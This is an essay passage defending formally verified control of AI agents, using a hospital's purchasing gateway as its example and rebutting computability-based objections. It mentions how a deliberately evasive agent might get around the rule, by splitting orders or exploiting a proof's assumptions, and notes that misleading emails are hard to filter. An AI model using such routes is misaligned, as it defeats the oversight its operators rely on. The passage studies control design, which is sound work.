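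Yao's point is a strong objection to relying on random tests. It is a much weaker objection to the gateway, because the gateway's proof covers agents that deliberately search for a way around the rule as well as agents that make random mistakes. A clever agent would have to find something the rule doesn't cover, such as splitting an order, or a flaw in one of the proof's assumptions.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check any one finite machine, given enough time, but objects that a system that modifies itself could turn into any of infinitely many finite machines. He also cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide in general whether a logical statement is true of all finite structures. But people can still prove particular statements for all of them. Turing's factorial proof covers every n, and the gateway's proof covers every version of the agent,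 as long as the agent can't change the gateway.

His other objection is that a supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, so somebody would have to audit the supervisor, and so on without end. That objection applies to a supervisor that has to predict everything the system might do. The gateway only compares a price with £10,000 and looks up an approval, so it can be far simpler than the agent it restricts.

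How general the agent is therefore matters less than how it can act. If it can only submit forms, its intelligence doesn't need to be limited. If it also writes software for the hospital, the hospital can demand a proof that each program meets its specification. Rejecting a safe program is less of a problem now that AI can write proofs, because the agent can rewrite the program until it finds a version it can prove correct. Each program still needs a specification, and the specification for a program that calculates doses must require more than that it doesn't crash.

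The critics are right about free text. If the agent may write emails to managers and suppliers, a filter has to recognise a misleading email before it goes out, and nobody can yet write a judge that does this reliably. Melo and colleagues themselves consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty. But the halting problem is not the reason, because a program that solved it could determine whether the hospital's agent will ever send a particular email, but not whether that email is misleading.
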